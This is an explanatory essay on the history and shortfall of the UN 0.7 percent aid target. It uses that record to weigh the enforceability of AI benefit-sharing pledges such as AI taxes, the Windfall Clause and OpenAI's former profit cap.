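# The unmet 0.7 percent aid target as a warning about AI benefit-sharing pledges

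## What the 0.7 percent target asks and who agreed to it

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked each rich country to try to give 0.7 percent of its national income every year as aid to poorer ones. Few have ever done so. The Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation counts four for 2025 in *Switzerland’s performance compared with other countries*. Writers on AI governance cite the target because companies and governments now make voluntary promises to share the gains of AI across borders, and the aid record shows how similar promises have fared over decades.

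### What counts as aid

The 0.7 percent target applies to official development assistance, or ODA. The OECD's *Official development assistance* defines this as aid that must come from a government or its agencies, have the economic development and welfare of developing countries as its main purpose, and be concessional, meaning on more generous terms than a commercial lender would offer. Grants and sufficiently generous loans qualify, but military equipment never does.

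The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), maintains this definition, publishes the figures and reviews its members' aid. *The Story of Official Development Assistance* (Führer, 1994) dates the committee's first meeting to 1961 and its adoption of the ODA concept to 1969, a year before the UN target. The DAC now has 33 members. Its founding mandate allows it to make recommendations but not to compel anyone to give.

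Gross national income (GNI) is the total income that a country's residents earn in a year. The 1970 target used gross national product (GNP), an older name for an equivalent concept. The ODA/GNI ratio is a donor's official development assistance (ODA) divided by its GNI, so a country with a GNI of $1 trillion meets the 0.7 percent target by giving $7 billion.

Since 2018 the DAC has counted loans differently in the headline ratio. Until then it counted cash flows. A government that lent $100 million on soft terms recorded $100 million of aid when it paid the money out, then subtracted each repayment of principal, so a fully repaid loan added up to zero. The DAC now counts the grant equivalent, the part of the loan that amounts to a gift. Statisticians discount all the future repayments, including interest, to their value today and subtract that value from the sum lent. If the repayments on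 the $100 million are worth $50 million today, the lender records $50 million of aid and deducts nothing later.

The change affected some countries' reported aid much more than others'. The OECD calculated that it added 3.5 percent to all members' combined aid in 2019, but 33 percent to Japan's. Devpolicy Blog's *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure* (2019) objected that the headline figures had become a broken series, and that the UN target is for actual net flows. The second objection fits the 1970 text, in which the Assembly specified a "net amount". The change made little difference to which countries met the target, at least at first. Development Initiatives' *Aid spending by DAC donors in 2018* lists the same five donors at 0.7 percent or above in 2017, on the old measure, and in 2018, on the new one.

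### From 1 percent to 0.7

Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, a study for the Center for Global Development, trace the 0.7 percent target to an earlier figure of 1 percent from the World Council of Churches. In 1958, the Council's central committee declared that the outlook for poor countries would be much more hopeful if at least 1 percent of national income went to helping them. The Council left no record of how it chose the figure. Clemens and Moss think it was a round number, about double the 0.5 percent of rich-country income that then flowed to poor countries from public and private sources combined.

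Accounts differ on what the 1 percent covered. In its short history of the target, the OECD places the figure among discussions of all capital flows, official and private. Führer, who ran the OECD's aid directorate from 1975 to 1993, took the Council to mean only grants and concessional loans. The Council's sentence "Far more grants and generous loans are essential" fits his reading better, but governments took up the wider version. In 1960 the General Assembly expressed the hope that assistance and capital together would reach about 1 percent of rich countries' combined income.

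This was a flawed target for governments because they do not control what their private investors do abroad. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, noted in October 1970 that counting private capital made Switzerland the top "donor" in some years (Kissinger, in *Action Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Because of this flaw, attention shifted to a sub-target for official money. Before the 1968 UN trade and development conference in New Delhi, the conference's secretariat suggested 0.75 percent, assuming that official flows would keep making up two thirds to three quarters of the total. The OECD credits the figure to the work of the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. The delegates did not adopt the 0.75 percent target. Some countries said they were ready to try for it, but others would not accept any precise ratio.

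The final step down to 0.7 was a political judgement. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, had helped create a commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, largely to win over legislatures, especially the US Congress. Sartaj Aziz, who worked on the commission's staff, told Clemens and Moss that 0.6 looked too modest because aid had already stood at 0.54 percent in 1961 and France had reached 0.72 by 1968. The staff debated 0.70 against 0.75 and chose 0.70 as a "simple, attainable and adequate" target.

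### The savings-gap arithmetic

The original 1 percent target had some basis in economics. In the early 1960s the development economists Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Hollis Chenery separately estimated how much investment poor countries needed to grow at a chosen rate, subtracted those countries' own savings, and treated the remainder as the need for foreign capital. Rosenstein-Rodan arrived at $5.7 billion a year, and Chenery at $7.4 billion for 1962 and $10–17 billion by 1970. Rich countries' combined income was about $1.03 trillion in 1961, so a need of around $10 billion was roughly 1 percent of it.

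Clemens and Moss rebuilt the calculation with 1963 figures for 58 low-income countries. They assumed that it takes $3.50 of capital to produce $1 of yearly output, and that output should grow by 6 percent a year.

- Investment needed: GDP of $98.5 billion × 3.5 × 6 percent = about $20.6 billion.
- Savings available at home: 13.1 percent of GDP, or $12.9 billion.
- Capital needed from abroad: about $7.8 billion, on the unrounded figures.
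- As a share of rich-country GDP of $1.23 trillion: 0.64 percent.

The last figure measures the need for all foreign capital, including private money, so its closeness to the UN's aid target is a coincidence. If aid supplies three quarters of that capital, as it did at the time, the aid share is 0.48 percent. For all developing countries, including middle-income ones, the same calculation gives 1.07 percent for capital and 0.80 percent for aid, which are the figures comparable to the UN's 1 percent and 0.7 percent.

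Applied to 2003 data, the method gives low-income countries a capital need of just 0.03 percent of rich-country GDP. Growth of 6 percent at $3.50 of capital per dollar of output requires investment of 21 percent of GDP in both 1963 and 2003. Low-income countries saved 13.1 percent of GDP in 1963 and 20.3 percent in 2003, so the gap shrank from about 8 percent of their GDP to less than 1 percent. The rich economies against which the gap is measured had also become much larger. By then, aid made up only about a third of the capital reaching low-income countries, which lowers the implied aid target to 0.01 percent of rich-country GDP. For developing countries as a whole, the calculated need is negative.

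Clemens and Moss conclude that the method is unsound, not that 0.01 percent is the right amount of aid or that donors were giving too much. They cite the economist William Easterly, who calculated that if aid had turned into investment and growth as the model assumes, Zambia's income per head would have reached $20,000 instead of about $600. They also think it is backwards to calculate what Ghana needs from the size of the French economy, though they accept the ratio as a fair rough measure of a donor's generosity.

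Their appendix strengthens the case against the arithmetic but weakens one of their claims. They describe the 1963 result of about 1 percent for all developing countries as exactly in line with the original estimates, but that result assumes 6 percent growth, the rate the UN adopted for the 1970s. At 5 percent, the UN's goal for the 1960s, the 1963 need for developing countries as a whole is slightly below zero. A formula whose result changes this much with one percentage point of growth could not have set a target to a tenth of a percent. A donor that gives 0.4 percent has therefore missed a political target, but its shortfall doesn't measure what poor countries lacked.

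### The words governments adopted

The UN General Assembly made 0.7 percent a UN target in resolution 2626, the *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970). Clemens and Moss date its adoption to 19 November 1970, but the resolution is dated 24 October. Paragraph 43 states the target in softer terms than the Pearson Commission had recommended a year earlier. Later UN texts changed the wording again.

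| Text | Operative words on 0.7 percent | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson Commission, 1969 | Donors should increase aid "to reach 0.70 per cent" | 1975 or shortly after, 1980 at the latest |
| Resolution 2626, 1970 | Each rich country "will exert its best efforts to reach" it | Middle of the 1970s |
| Resolution 35/56, 1980 | Aid will rise "with a view to reaching and where possible surpassing" it | Best efforts by 1985, and no later than the second half of the 1980s |
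| Monterrey conference, 2002 | Countries below it should "make concrete efforts toward the target" | None |

Pearson asked donor countries to reach the target, but the Assembly asked them only to try, which lawyers would call a best-efforts commitment. Nobody defined how much effort would be enough.

Clemens and Moss quote a shortened version of the UN General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Third United Nations Development Decade* (1980) and infer that governments promised to exceed 0.7 percent only "where possible". In the full text, "where possible" applies to surpassing the target, while reaching it is the stated aim of the increase. The Assembly also called 0.7 percent "the agreed international target" and set a new deadline. The Assembly still asked for best efforts, so Clemens and Moss are right about the kind of commitment, but this was the firmest of the UN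 versions. The Monterrey declaration, which some fifty heads of state or government attended in person to endorse, was weaker and set no deadline.

### Why the United States and Switzerland stood apart

Switzerland joined the DAC in 1968 but did not become a UN member until 2002, and it did not adopt the target.

The United States took part in the discussions but chose not to commit to the target. *National Security Decision Memorandum 76*, in the U.S. State Department's records, sets out the president's decisions on foreign aid, which Kissinger issued in August 1970. Washington would "avoid any pledges" to meet targets tying aid to GNP, while trying not to damage their usefulness to other donors. The administration was worried about how Congress would react. C. Fred Bergsten, who advised on aid in Nixon's White House, told Clemens and Moss that he found the intellectual case for 0.7 percent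 unconvincing and thought a commitment would be counterproductive with the legislators who had to approve the money.

The administration had to choose a position for the UN debate in October, and Kissinger gave Nixon three options: a vague reaffirmation of the older 1 percent target, a commitment to ask Congress for 10 percent more aid each year, or no new commitment. All the president's domestic advisers wanted no new commitment. Kissinger recommended the vague reaffirmation, and the White House approved it. He acknowledged that the proposed statement would imply that the world should not expect the United States to reach even 1 percent in the foreseeable future, "or perhaps ever".

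The committee that prepared the resolution approved it on 16 October without a vote, "taking into account the formal statements of delegations", according to the UN General Assembly's *Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970). The United States was among the many countries that made such statements. According to the OECD's history, it supported the resolution's general aims but did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables. The absence of a vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that every government accepted every paragraph.

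### Was it a promise?

Clemens and Moss argue that before 2005 no government had agreed in any UN forum to reach 0.7 percent. Rich countries, they write, "promised to walk uphill, but not to attain the summit". Campaigners, many officials and other scholars have described the target as an existing commitment. Oxfam called it "the long-promised UN aid target", and James Wolfensohn, as president of the World Bank, repeatedly urged governments to honour their "commitment". In *A proposal for a new universal development commitment*, Glennie, Gulrajani and colleagues (2019) call it a 50-year-old commitment that most OECD countries have accepted, at least in principle. They say the United States accepted the target's legitimacy at Monterrey, where Clemens and Moss see no change in the American position.

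The resolution supports the campaigners more than Clemens and Moss allow. In paragraph 12 governments "pledge themselves" to pursue the policies that follow, and in paragraph 19 they "solemnly resolve to adopt and implement" them. This is the language of commitment, but what they commit to in paragraph 43 is only to try. The campaigners have stronger support in the first half of that same sentence in paragraph 43, which gets much less attention. There the Assembly wrote that each rich country "will progressively increase" its aid, with no mention of best efforts.

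The target's wording is closer to a promise to try to reach 0.7 percent than to a promise to reach it. Under the stricter reading, every donor that accepted the target and was below 0.7 percent after 1975 broke its word. Under the looser one, it is fair to call the target "unmet" wherever aid is below 0.7 percent, but calling it "broken" requires more evidence, such as years in which a donor below the target let its ratio fall. A critic would have to show that a government had not made the effort, and with no agreed test of effort, the government could nearly always answer that it had. The charge is easier to make against the European governments that went beyond the UN wording in 2005 and pledged to reach 0.7 percent by 2015.

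## What donors gave and why most fell short

### The share shrank as donors grew richer

DAC members gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined GNI, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1 percent less in real terms than the year before, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors (the 33 members and Romania, an associate) gave less. Only Norway (1.03 percent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72) exceeded the 0.7 percent target.

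The size of the gap follows from these figures.

- Combined GNI: $174.3 billion ÷ 0.0026 = about $67 trillion.
- Aid at 0.7 percent of that: about $469 billion.
- Shortfall: about $295 billion.

The OECD rounds the share to two decimals, so the true shortfall could be from $286 billion to $304 billion. To meet the target, donors would have had to give about 2.7 times as much as they did.

Aid fell far short of the target in better years too. The OECD's growth rates for aid and GDP imply a share of about 0.37 percent in 2023, the peak of a rise that began with the pandemic and continued with the war in Ukraine. Over a longer period the share fell, from 0.54 percent in 1961 to 0.24 percent in 1998. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) takes the 1998 figure from DAC data. Rich countries' combined income rose from about $1 trillion in 1961 to $67 trillion in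 2025. Inflation and new members explain much of that increase, but people in donor countries also became far richer, while their governments gave about half as large a share.

The OECD expects aid to keep falling as a share of donors' national income. Its *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses the older net measure, puts the share at 0.25 percent for 2025, 0.23 percent for 2026 and 0.21 percent for 2028. If every donor kept its 2025 share, aid in 2028 would be 4.4 percent above its 2025 level. The OECD instead projects that it will be 9.9 percent below that level. Even this may be optimistic, because the forecasters assume a constant share for donors that have published no plans.

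Economic downturns are a poor explanation for why most donors fell short. Donors' aid grew by 4.0 percent in 2020, when their GDP shrank by 4.1 percent, and fell by almost a quarter in 2025, when their economies grew by 1.7 percent.

### Nobody can penalise a donor

A donor that misses 0.7 percent faces only criticism from its peers, which its government is free to disregard. The DAC examines each member's aid policies about once every five years (OECD, 2019) and publishes its findings. In the latest review of Sweden, published on 18 November 2026, the reviewers praised the country as still one of the world's best donors but criticised it for sending less aid to the most vulnerable countries, according to *OECD riktar ris och ros mot Sveriges bistånd* in the Swedish newspaper Syre (Johansson, 2026).

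Because missing the target carries no penalty, a government can keep the promise on paper without meeting it. Dóchas, the network of Irish aid charities, says Ireland's coalition still promises 0.7 percent in its programme for government. Irish aid fell by 22.5 percent in 2025, largely because the government spent less on refugees in Ireland. Dóchas calculates that the extra €55 million announced for 2026 will only hold spending steady.

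### Aid competes with voters' other priorities

Governments decide aid spending in their national budgets, where it competes with pensions, hospitals and armies. The people who receive aid cannot vote against a cut. Recently, aid has competed mainly with defence. *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Liang and Tian, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that many DAC governments justify aid cuts by military need. But the savings are small compared with the military increases those governments plan, including in Germany and Britain, the two countries the study examines closely.

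According to SIPRI figures, DAC members spent $204 billion on aid and $1.36 trillion on their armed forces in 2022, so abolishing aid would have paid for a 15 percent rise in military spending. That makes it hard to believe that rearmament forced governments to cut aid. More plausibly, they cut it because doing so would anger the fewest voters.

Aid to Ukraine shows how fast donors can find money when their own security is at stake. It rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023. In 2025, counting money from the EU's institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, the most any country has received in a single year. Nearly half came through one loan scheme. All the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. This fits an older finding by the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, cited by Kopczuk and colleagues, that political and strategic considerations shape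 where aid goes much more than recipients' poverty does.

### How much a foreigner counts

Kopczuk and colleagues tried to infer from aid budgets how much rich countries value foreigners. They modelled 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's population. Each government in the model levies a flat income tax and pays everyone the same cash grant. A higher tax makes incomes more equal but leads people to work less, and the government chooses the rate that balances the two.

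When each country in the model redistributed only among its own citizens, world inequality hardly changed. The Gini coefficient of consumption, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, stayed at about 0.69. Under a single world tax that weighted everyone's welfare equally, the best rate was 62 percent and every person on Earth received a grant of $3,112 a year. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.25, even though people on average worked less than half as much. The United States would have sent $16,432 per American abroad, compared with the $33 per American it actually gave in aid in 1998. The model already accounts for the harm that taxes do to work, so that harm cannot explain why aid is so small.

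Next they ran the reasoning backwards. A government that spends as it thinks best will keep giving until the last dollar does equal good, by its own standards, at home and abroad:

λ(home) = (1 − a) × b × λ(abroad)

Here λ is the welfare gained from one more dollar of public money, *a* is the share of aid lost to waste or corruption, and *b* is the weight the donor gives to a foreigner compared with a citizen. The model supplies both values of λ, so (1 − a) × b is the only unknown. After adjusting for differences in the cost of living, Kopczuk and colleagues estimate that, for the United States as donor, this product is 0.16 for the average foreigner, 0.0035 for an Indian and 0.0005 for an Ethiopian.

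These low weights could reflect distrust of aid as well as indifference to foreigners. A government that valued Ethiopians as highly as Americans would still give this little if it thought nearly all aid was wasted. If a government believed that 5 percent of the money arrived, its implied weight on an Ethiopian would be 1/100 rather than 1/2000. The estimates for poor countries also depend heavily on how much the modeller assumes society dislikes inequality. Across the three settings that Kopczuk and colleagues tried, the weight on an Indian ranges from 0.0235 to 0.0001, while the average for all foreigners ranges only from 0.20 to 0.14. The 1/2000 figure is therefore a rough estimate at best, though the weight on people in poor countries is tiny in every version.

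Free-riding is another reason the shortfall may not reflect pure indifference. A donor that wants less world poverty also benefits when another donor pays to reduce it. Each donor therefore has a reason to hold back, and together they give less than they would all accept under a binding deal. The abstract of the 2005 journal version, reproduced in the forum post *Allocating global aid to maximize utility*, names this problem.

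The events of 2025 allow a crude test of whether donors had been holding back mainly because the United States was paying. If they had, its withdrawal should have led others to give more, but only eight did. By contrast, when American aid to Ukraine fell by 91 percent, 23 DAC countries raised theirs and the EU's institutions increased theirs by 65 percent. Free-riding seems to matter where donors care strongly about the result. For the poorest countries, low regard for foreigners or low trust in aid looks like the bigger cause. This evidence is thin because it covers only one year, when defence spending was also squeezing many budgets.

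### Spending at home that counts as aid

The counting rules make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Donors may count as aid what they spend on refugees from developing countries during the refugees' first twelve months in the donor country. These costs came to $23.0 billion in 2025, or 13.2 percent of all DAC aid. Excluding these costs, donors gave about 0.23 percent of GNI.

According to the UK government's *Statistics on International Development* (2026), British aid rose from about 0.5 percent of GNI in 2021 to 0.58 percent in 2023 because ministers added money for refugees in Britain. This moved the ratio towards the UN target without a matching rise in spending abroad. The extra money did not cover all the refugee costs. *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a report by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), found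 that spending on refugees and asylum seekers had sharply reduced the aid available for use overseas. Refugee costs still made up 18.3 percent of British aid in 2025.

### Europe's promise for 2015

In May 2005 the fifteen older members of the European Union pledged to reach 0.7 percent by 2015, and those that had joined since 2002 said they would strive for 0.33 percent by the same year. Anyone could use the OECD's figures to check whether they did.

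Five of the fifteen met the 0.7 percent target in 2015: Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. All but Britain had already met it in 2005, so a decade of promises with deadlines added one country. The ten that missed the target suffered no consequence beyond bad publicity. Britain and the Netherlands have since fallen below it. In 2025 the 23 EU countries in the DAC, including newer members, gave $86.5 billion, or 0.42 percent of their GNI. At 0.7 percent they would have given about $144 billion.

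### What Britain's law lets anyone enforce

Britain's three main parties all promised in 2010 to reach 0.7 percent and to write the target into law. The government reached it in 2013, and Parliament passed the law two years later. Section 1 of the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the responsible minister to ensure that the country meets the target every year.

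If the target is missed, Section 2 requires the minister to give Parliament a statement that explains why, referring where relevant to the economy, the public finances or events abroad, and that describes any steps taken to meet the target the following year. Section 3 makes this statement "the only means of securing accountability" and provides that missing the target does not affect the lawfulness of anything anyone does. A charity, a recipient government or an MP therefore has no grounds to sue over a missed target.

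According to Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, a select committee had already warned MPs in 2010 that the accountability measures in a nearly identical draft would give the government "an easy excuse for not meeting the target". The Commons committee on the final bill approved both clauses in five minutes. In the Lords, Lord Forsyth objected that the bill "simply imposes a duty to tell Parliament" when the money has not been spent.

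In November 2020 the UK government announced a "temporary" cut in aid to 0.5 percent because of the pandemic. Ministers first said they would change the law, then decided by March 2021 that they didn't need to. In July 2021 MPs backed, by 35 votes, a non-binding motion to return aid to 0.7 percent only once the government had stopped borrowing for day-to-day spending and underlying debt was falling. A later Labour government kept those conditions, and in February 2025 it announced a further cut, to 0.3 percent by 2027, to pay for defence.

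Labour has nonetheless done what the Act requires. Its statement for 2024, the UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), is a few paragraphs long. Ministers said that fiscal circumstances had not allowed the UK to spend 0.7 percent of GNI on aid, and that forecasts showed the tests for returning to that level would not be met before the next election.

The government has since weakened its commitment even to the lower figure. In March 2025 ministers stopped adjusting the aid budget for changes in GNI (Zublin, 2025, *UK opts to disconnect development from gross national income*). Aid was 0.43 percent of GNI that year. An MP later asked whether Britain would at least reach 0.3 percent in 2027 and 2028. The minister replied that aid "may be above or below 0.3%" in any given year (UK Parliament, 2026, *Development Aid*). The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK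 Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* calculates that the UK will miss the target by £412 million in 2027.

Under current plans, British aid will fall in cash terms from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027–28, according to an ICAI analysis reported in Civil Society's *‘Devastating picture’ as UK aid expected to fall to historic low*. ICAI saw no evidence in those plans of a return to 0.7 percent. The plans could still change, because Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister within days of their publication in July 2026 (Hill 2026, *Little Britain or Great Britain?*).

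Britain gave 0.7 percent every year from 2013 to 2020, including the first year of the pandemic. This seemed to support the Act's backers, who had argued that embarrassment would keep ministers to the target. But Britain had already met the target for two years before the Act existed, while all the main parties agreed on it. When that agreement broke down, ministers had to explain the shortfall each year, but the Act did not make them provide the money. Fox thinks the government should be honest enough to amend or repeal it.

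### The donors above the line

Neither wealth nor equality at home is enough to explain the aid given by Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Luxembourg. In 1999 figures tabulated by Kopczuk and colleagues, the five countries in the sample with the highest income per head were Luxembourg, Switzerland, Norway, Japan and Denmark, yet Switzerland and Japan fall well short of 0.7 percent. Incomes in the four donor countries were unusually equal, but so were incomes in Austria and Belgium, which also miss the target.

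A better explanation is that these countries made giving a set share of national income part of their own politics. Sweden and Norway long aimed for about 1 percent, well above the UN's 0.7 percent target, so they still met the target after a poor year or a modest cut. Sweden was giving 1.02 percent around the time of its 2019 peer review, according to IISD's *OECD Reviews Sweden’s ODA Performance for Sustainable Development*. Denmark, at 0.72 percent, has almost no margin.

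The Swedish government that took office in 2022 replaced the country's 1 percent goal with a fixed sum in kronor, which becomes a smaller share of GNI each year as the economy grows. If a budget worth 0.80 percent of GNI is frozen while GNI grows by 4 percent a year in cash terms, it falls to 0.71 percent after three years and 0.68 percent after four. Britain's switch to cash budgets has the same effect.

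Sweden's reported aid nevertheless rose by 9.6 percent in 2025. Amland (2026) explains in *Sweden’s aid surge rests on future promises, sharp drop looms* that the government booked more than $1 billion of multi-year pledges to the World Bank and the Green Climate Fund in that one year, which caused the increase and hid a three-year budget freeze. In Global Bar Magazine's *OECD-DAC* (2026), Carsten Staur, who chairs the DAC, expects Sweden to fall below 0.7 percent in 2028 on current budget forecasts, for the first time since 1974. His forecast rests on the plans of a government that was on its way out after the September 2026 election, and a new majority could restore the old rule that the last one dropped. The Center for Global Development's *After Sweden’s Election* (2026) urges the next government to provide predictable finance and return to a focus on poverty.

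### Did the target raise aid at all?

Most donors accepted the target at about the same time, which leaves few countries for comparison. The two exceptions were the United States and Switzerland. The United States gave 0.10 percent in 1998, the lowest share of the 21 donors then in the DAC. Switzerland gave roughly 0.36 percent, well above the average of 0.24 percent, based on the population, income and aid figures in Kopczuk and colleagues' data. Accepting the target was evidently neither necessary for above-average giving nor enough to secure it.

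The fall in the combined share after 1961 also suggests that the target had a weak effect, though aid might have fallen further without it. Only fifteen countries have ever reached 0.7 percent, according to Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers*. Britain is the best evidence that the target can raise aid. Its aid rose from below 0.3 percent of GNI in 1999 to 0.7 percent in 2013, after rival parties had put the UN's figure in their manifestos. The target may have created that consensus, or merely given politicians who already wanted more aid a figure to agree on. Either way, it raised British aid only while the governing parties supported it.

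## What AI benefit-sharing pledges promise and who could enforce them

### The argument from the aid record

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic or social benefits, through resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, or money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options and cites the 0.7 percent target twice. It was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

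The paper first mentions the 0.7 percent aid target when discussing taxes. A government could share AI's gains simply by taxing AI profits and raising its aid budget. But only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the target in 2023, which the paper cites as a sign of how hard it is to persuade voters to be generous abroad.

Their second use of the target matters more, because it extends to promises of every kind, including those of companies. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

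1. Rich countries have had the 0.7 percent target for decades, and only a handful have met it.
2. Sharing AI's benefits would also require governments or companies to bear costs that often run against their own interests.
3. Courts can enforce domestic law, but international commitments often have no strong enforcement behind them.
4. Poorer countries would therefore probably doubt promises made by AI companies or by frontier AI states, the countries that host the most advanced developers (chiefly the United States and China).

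This claim is about what recipients would believe, not a forecast that AI pledges will fail. Dennis and colleagues offer it as one reason why benefit sharing "may be intractable". They hope frontier AI states could offer benefits in return for cooperation on AI safety rules, but a government that expects the payments to stop has less reason to accept the rules.

Two of the premises need qualifying. Dennis and colleagues describe the aid record as a failure to fulfil commitments, though most donors promised only their best efforts. The third premise is much weaker for companies than for governments, because a charity can sue a company that breaks a contract, but nobody can sue a government for missing the UN target.

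In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) observe that governments often choose domestic projects over foreign ones that would do more good per dollar. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, expects that it will be hard to get governments to tax powerful domestic industries, and harder to get multinational companies to commit to global contributions.

The main financial schemes differ most in who could enforce payment. Only OpenAI's profit cap has ever taken effect.

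| Scheme | Who pays, and how much | What triggers payment | Who receives it | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI taxes for aid | AI companies, through their governments; no set amount | A tax law and a bigger aid budget | Countries that receive aid | Governments can compel companies; nobody can compel governments |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign; 1 to 50 percent of profit above a threshold | Annual profit above 0.1 percent of world output | Organisations that spend it for the common good | Those organisations, in court |
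| OpenAI's profit cap (ended 2025) | OpenAI; all returns above the cap | Investors reaching their maximum return | OpenAI's non-profit | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general |
| Global Fund for AI | Governments, charities and companies; $1–3 billion at first | Each donor's own decision | Countries with the least AI capacity | Nobody |
| Global dividend | Undecided | Undecided | Individuals, the poorest first | Undecided |

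### Taxing AI profits to pay for aid

This scheme needs no new institution, because governments already tax corporate profits and run aid programmes. Dennis and colleagues think this might be enough if AI companies produce a large part of a country's output, or if AI speeds up growth in general. They don't suggest a tax rate or a share for aid.

The difficulty starts once the money reaches the treasury, where aid competes with voters' other priorities. The 0.7 percent record is direct evidence for this scheme because the money would pass through the same national budgets. The United States, which would collect much of the revenue, never accepted the target and cut its aid by more than half in 2025. China, the other main frontier AI state, does not belong to the DAC.

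O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than corporate giving, and that companies might comply with them more reliably. But they expect taxation to redistribute the gains almost entirely within rich countries, because those countries will probably host the most successful AI companies.

### How the Windfall Clause works

The Windfall Clause is meant to get around national budgets. An AI company would sign a contract, before anyone knew whether it would become enormously rich, to give away part of any extreme profits. O'Keefe and colleagues treat annual pre-tax profits of at least 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a windfall. They illustrate the idea with this schedule:

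| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, as with income tax, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second band would let everyone test the system while little money was at stake. They would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

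The thresholds are very high. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product that year. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits in the second band, and they found no company in history that had reached the third.

The worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

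- First $268 billion of profit, at 0 percent: nothing.
- Next $2.412 trillion, at 1 percent: $24.12 billion.
- Remaining $2.32 trillion, at 20 percent: $464 billion.
- Total payment: $488.12 billion, or 9.8 percent of the profit.

That is nearly three times what all DAC members gave in 2025, even before adjusting for inflation since 2010. A company closer to today's size would owe far less. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion of profit would pay nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 percent on the other $80 billion, for a total of $800 million, or 0.4 percent of its profit. The 20 percent rate would start only at $1.2 trillion of annual profit.

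A company can also grow very fast without reaching a profit trigger. Suppose an AI company's revenue rises tenfold in a year to $70 billion, but the company spends slightly more than that on computing power and staff. It makes a loss, so it owes nothing. Even if all $70 billion were profit, the company would fall short of the $120 billion at which payments start.

Companies also have some control over how much profit they report. Yelizarova objects that they can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and so put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues would reduce the problem by counting the profits of a company's affiliates together with its own. They also consider basing the payment on a company's stock market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders, though a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

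### Would a court enforce it?

The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good, and that could sue if the company did not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat the clause as binding. If the distributor took on duties in return, such as setting up programmes, the clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts have also traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charities that take on no duties in return, though California and New York require that someone has acted on the promise.

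A shareholder might try to stop the payment. Directors must act in the company's interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allow charitable gifts only if they are "reasonable". The courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving as a guide. That limit is 10 percent of taxable income, and a windfall payment could exceed it.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments were worth about $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiplying that by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return,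 the company would gain goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps gentler regulation.

This defence works best for companies that are unlikely ever to owe anything. If the chance of a windfall were 50 percent, the same calculation would give an expected cost of about $32 billion, which directors would struggle to call reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a company's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises. So the best time to get signatures is early, when a windfall seems so unlikely that the pledge looks almost worthless.

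It is also unclear whether anyone could win a lawsuit against a company that earned more than 1 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might find loopholes, outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving distributors an ownership stake, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court. Poor countries and their citizens would have no automatic right to sue, though one option in the proposal would let individuals challenge how distributors manage the money.

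The Windfall Clause remains a proposal. Dennis and colleagues found that, apart from OpenAI, no company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to share profits above a set level. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests but doesn't oblige them to give any money away.

### How OpenAI's profit cap ended

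OpenAI began as a non-profit and restructured as a "capped-profit" company in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, which could spend it as it saw fit and did not have to reserve any of it for poorer countries.

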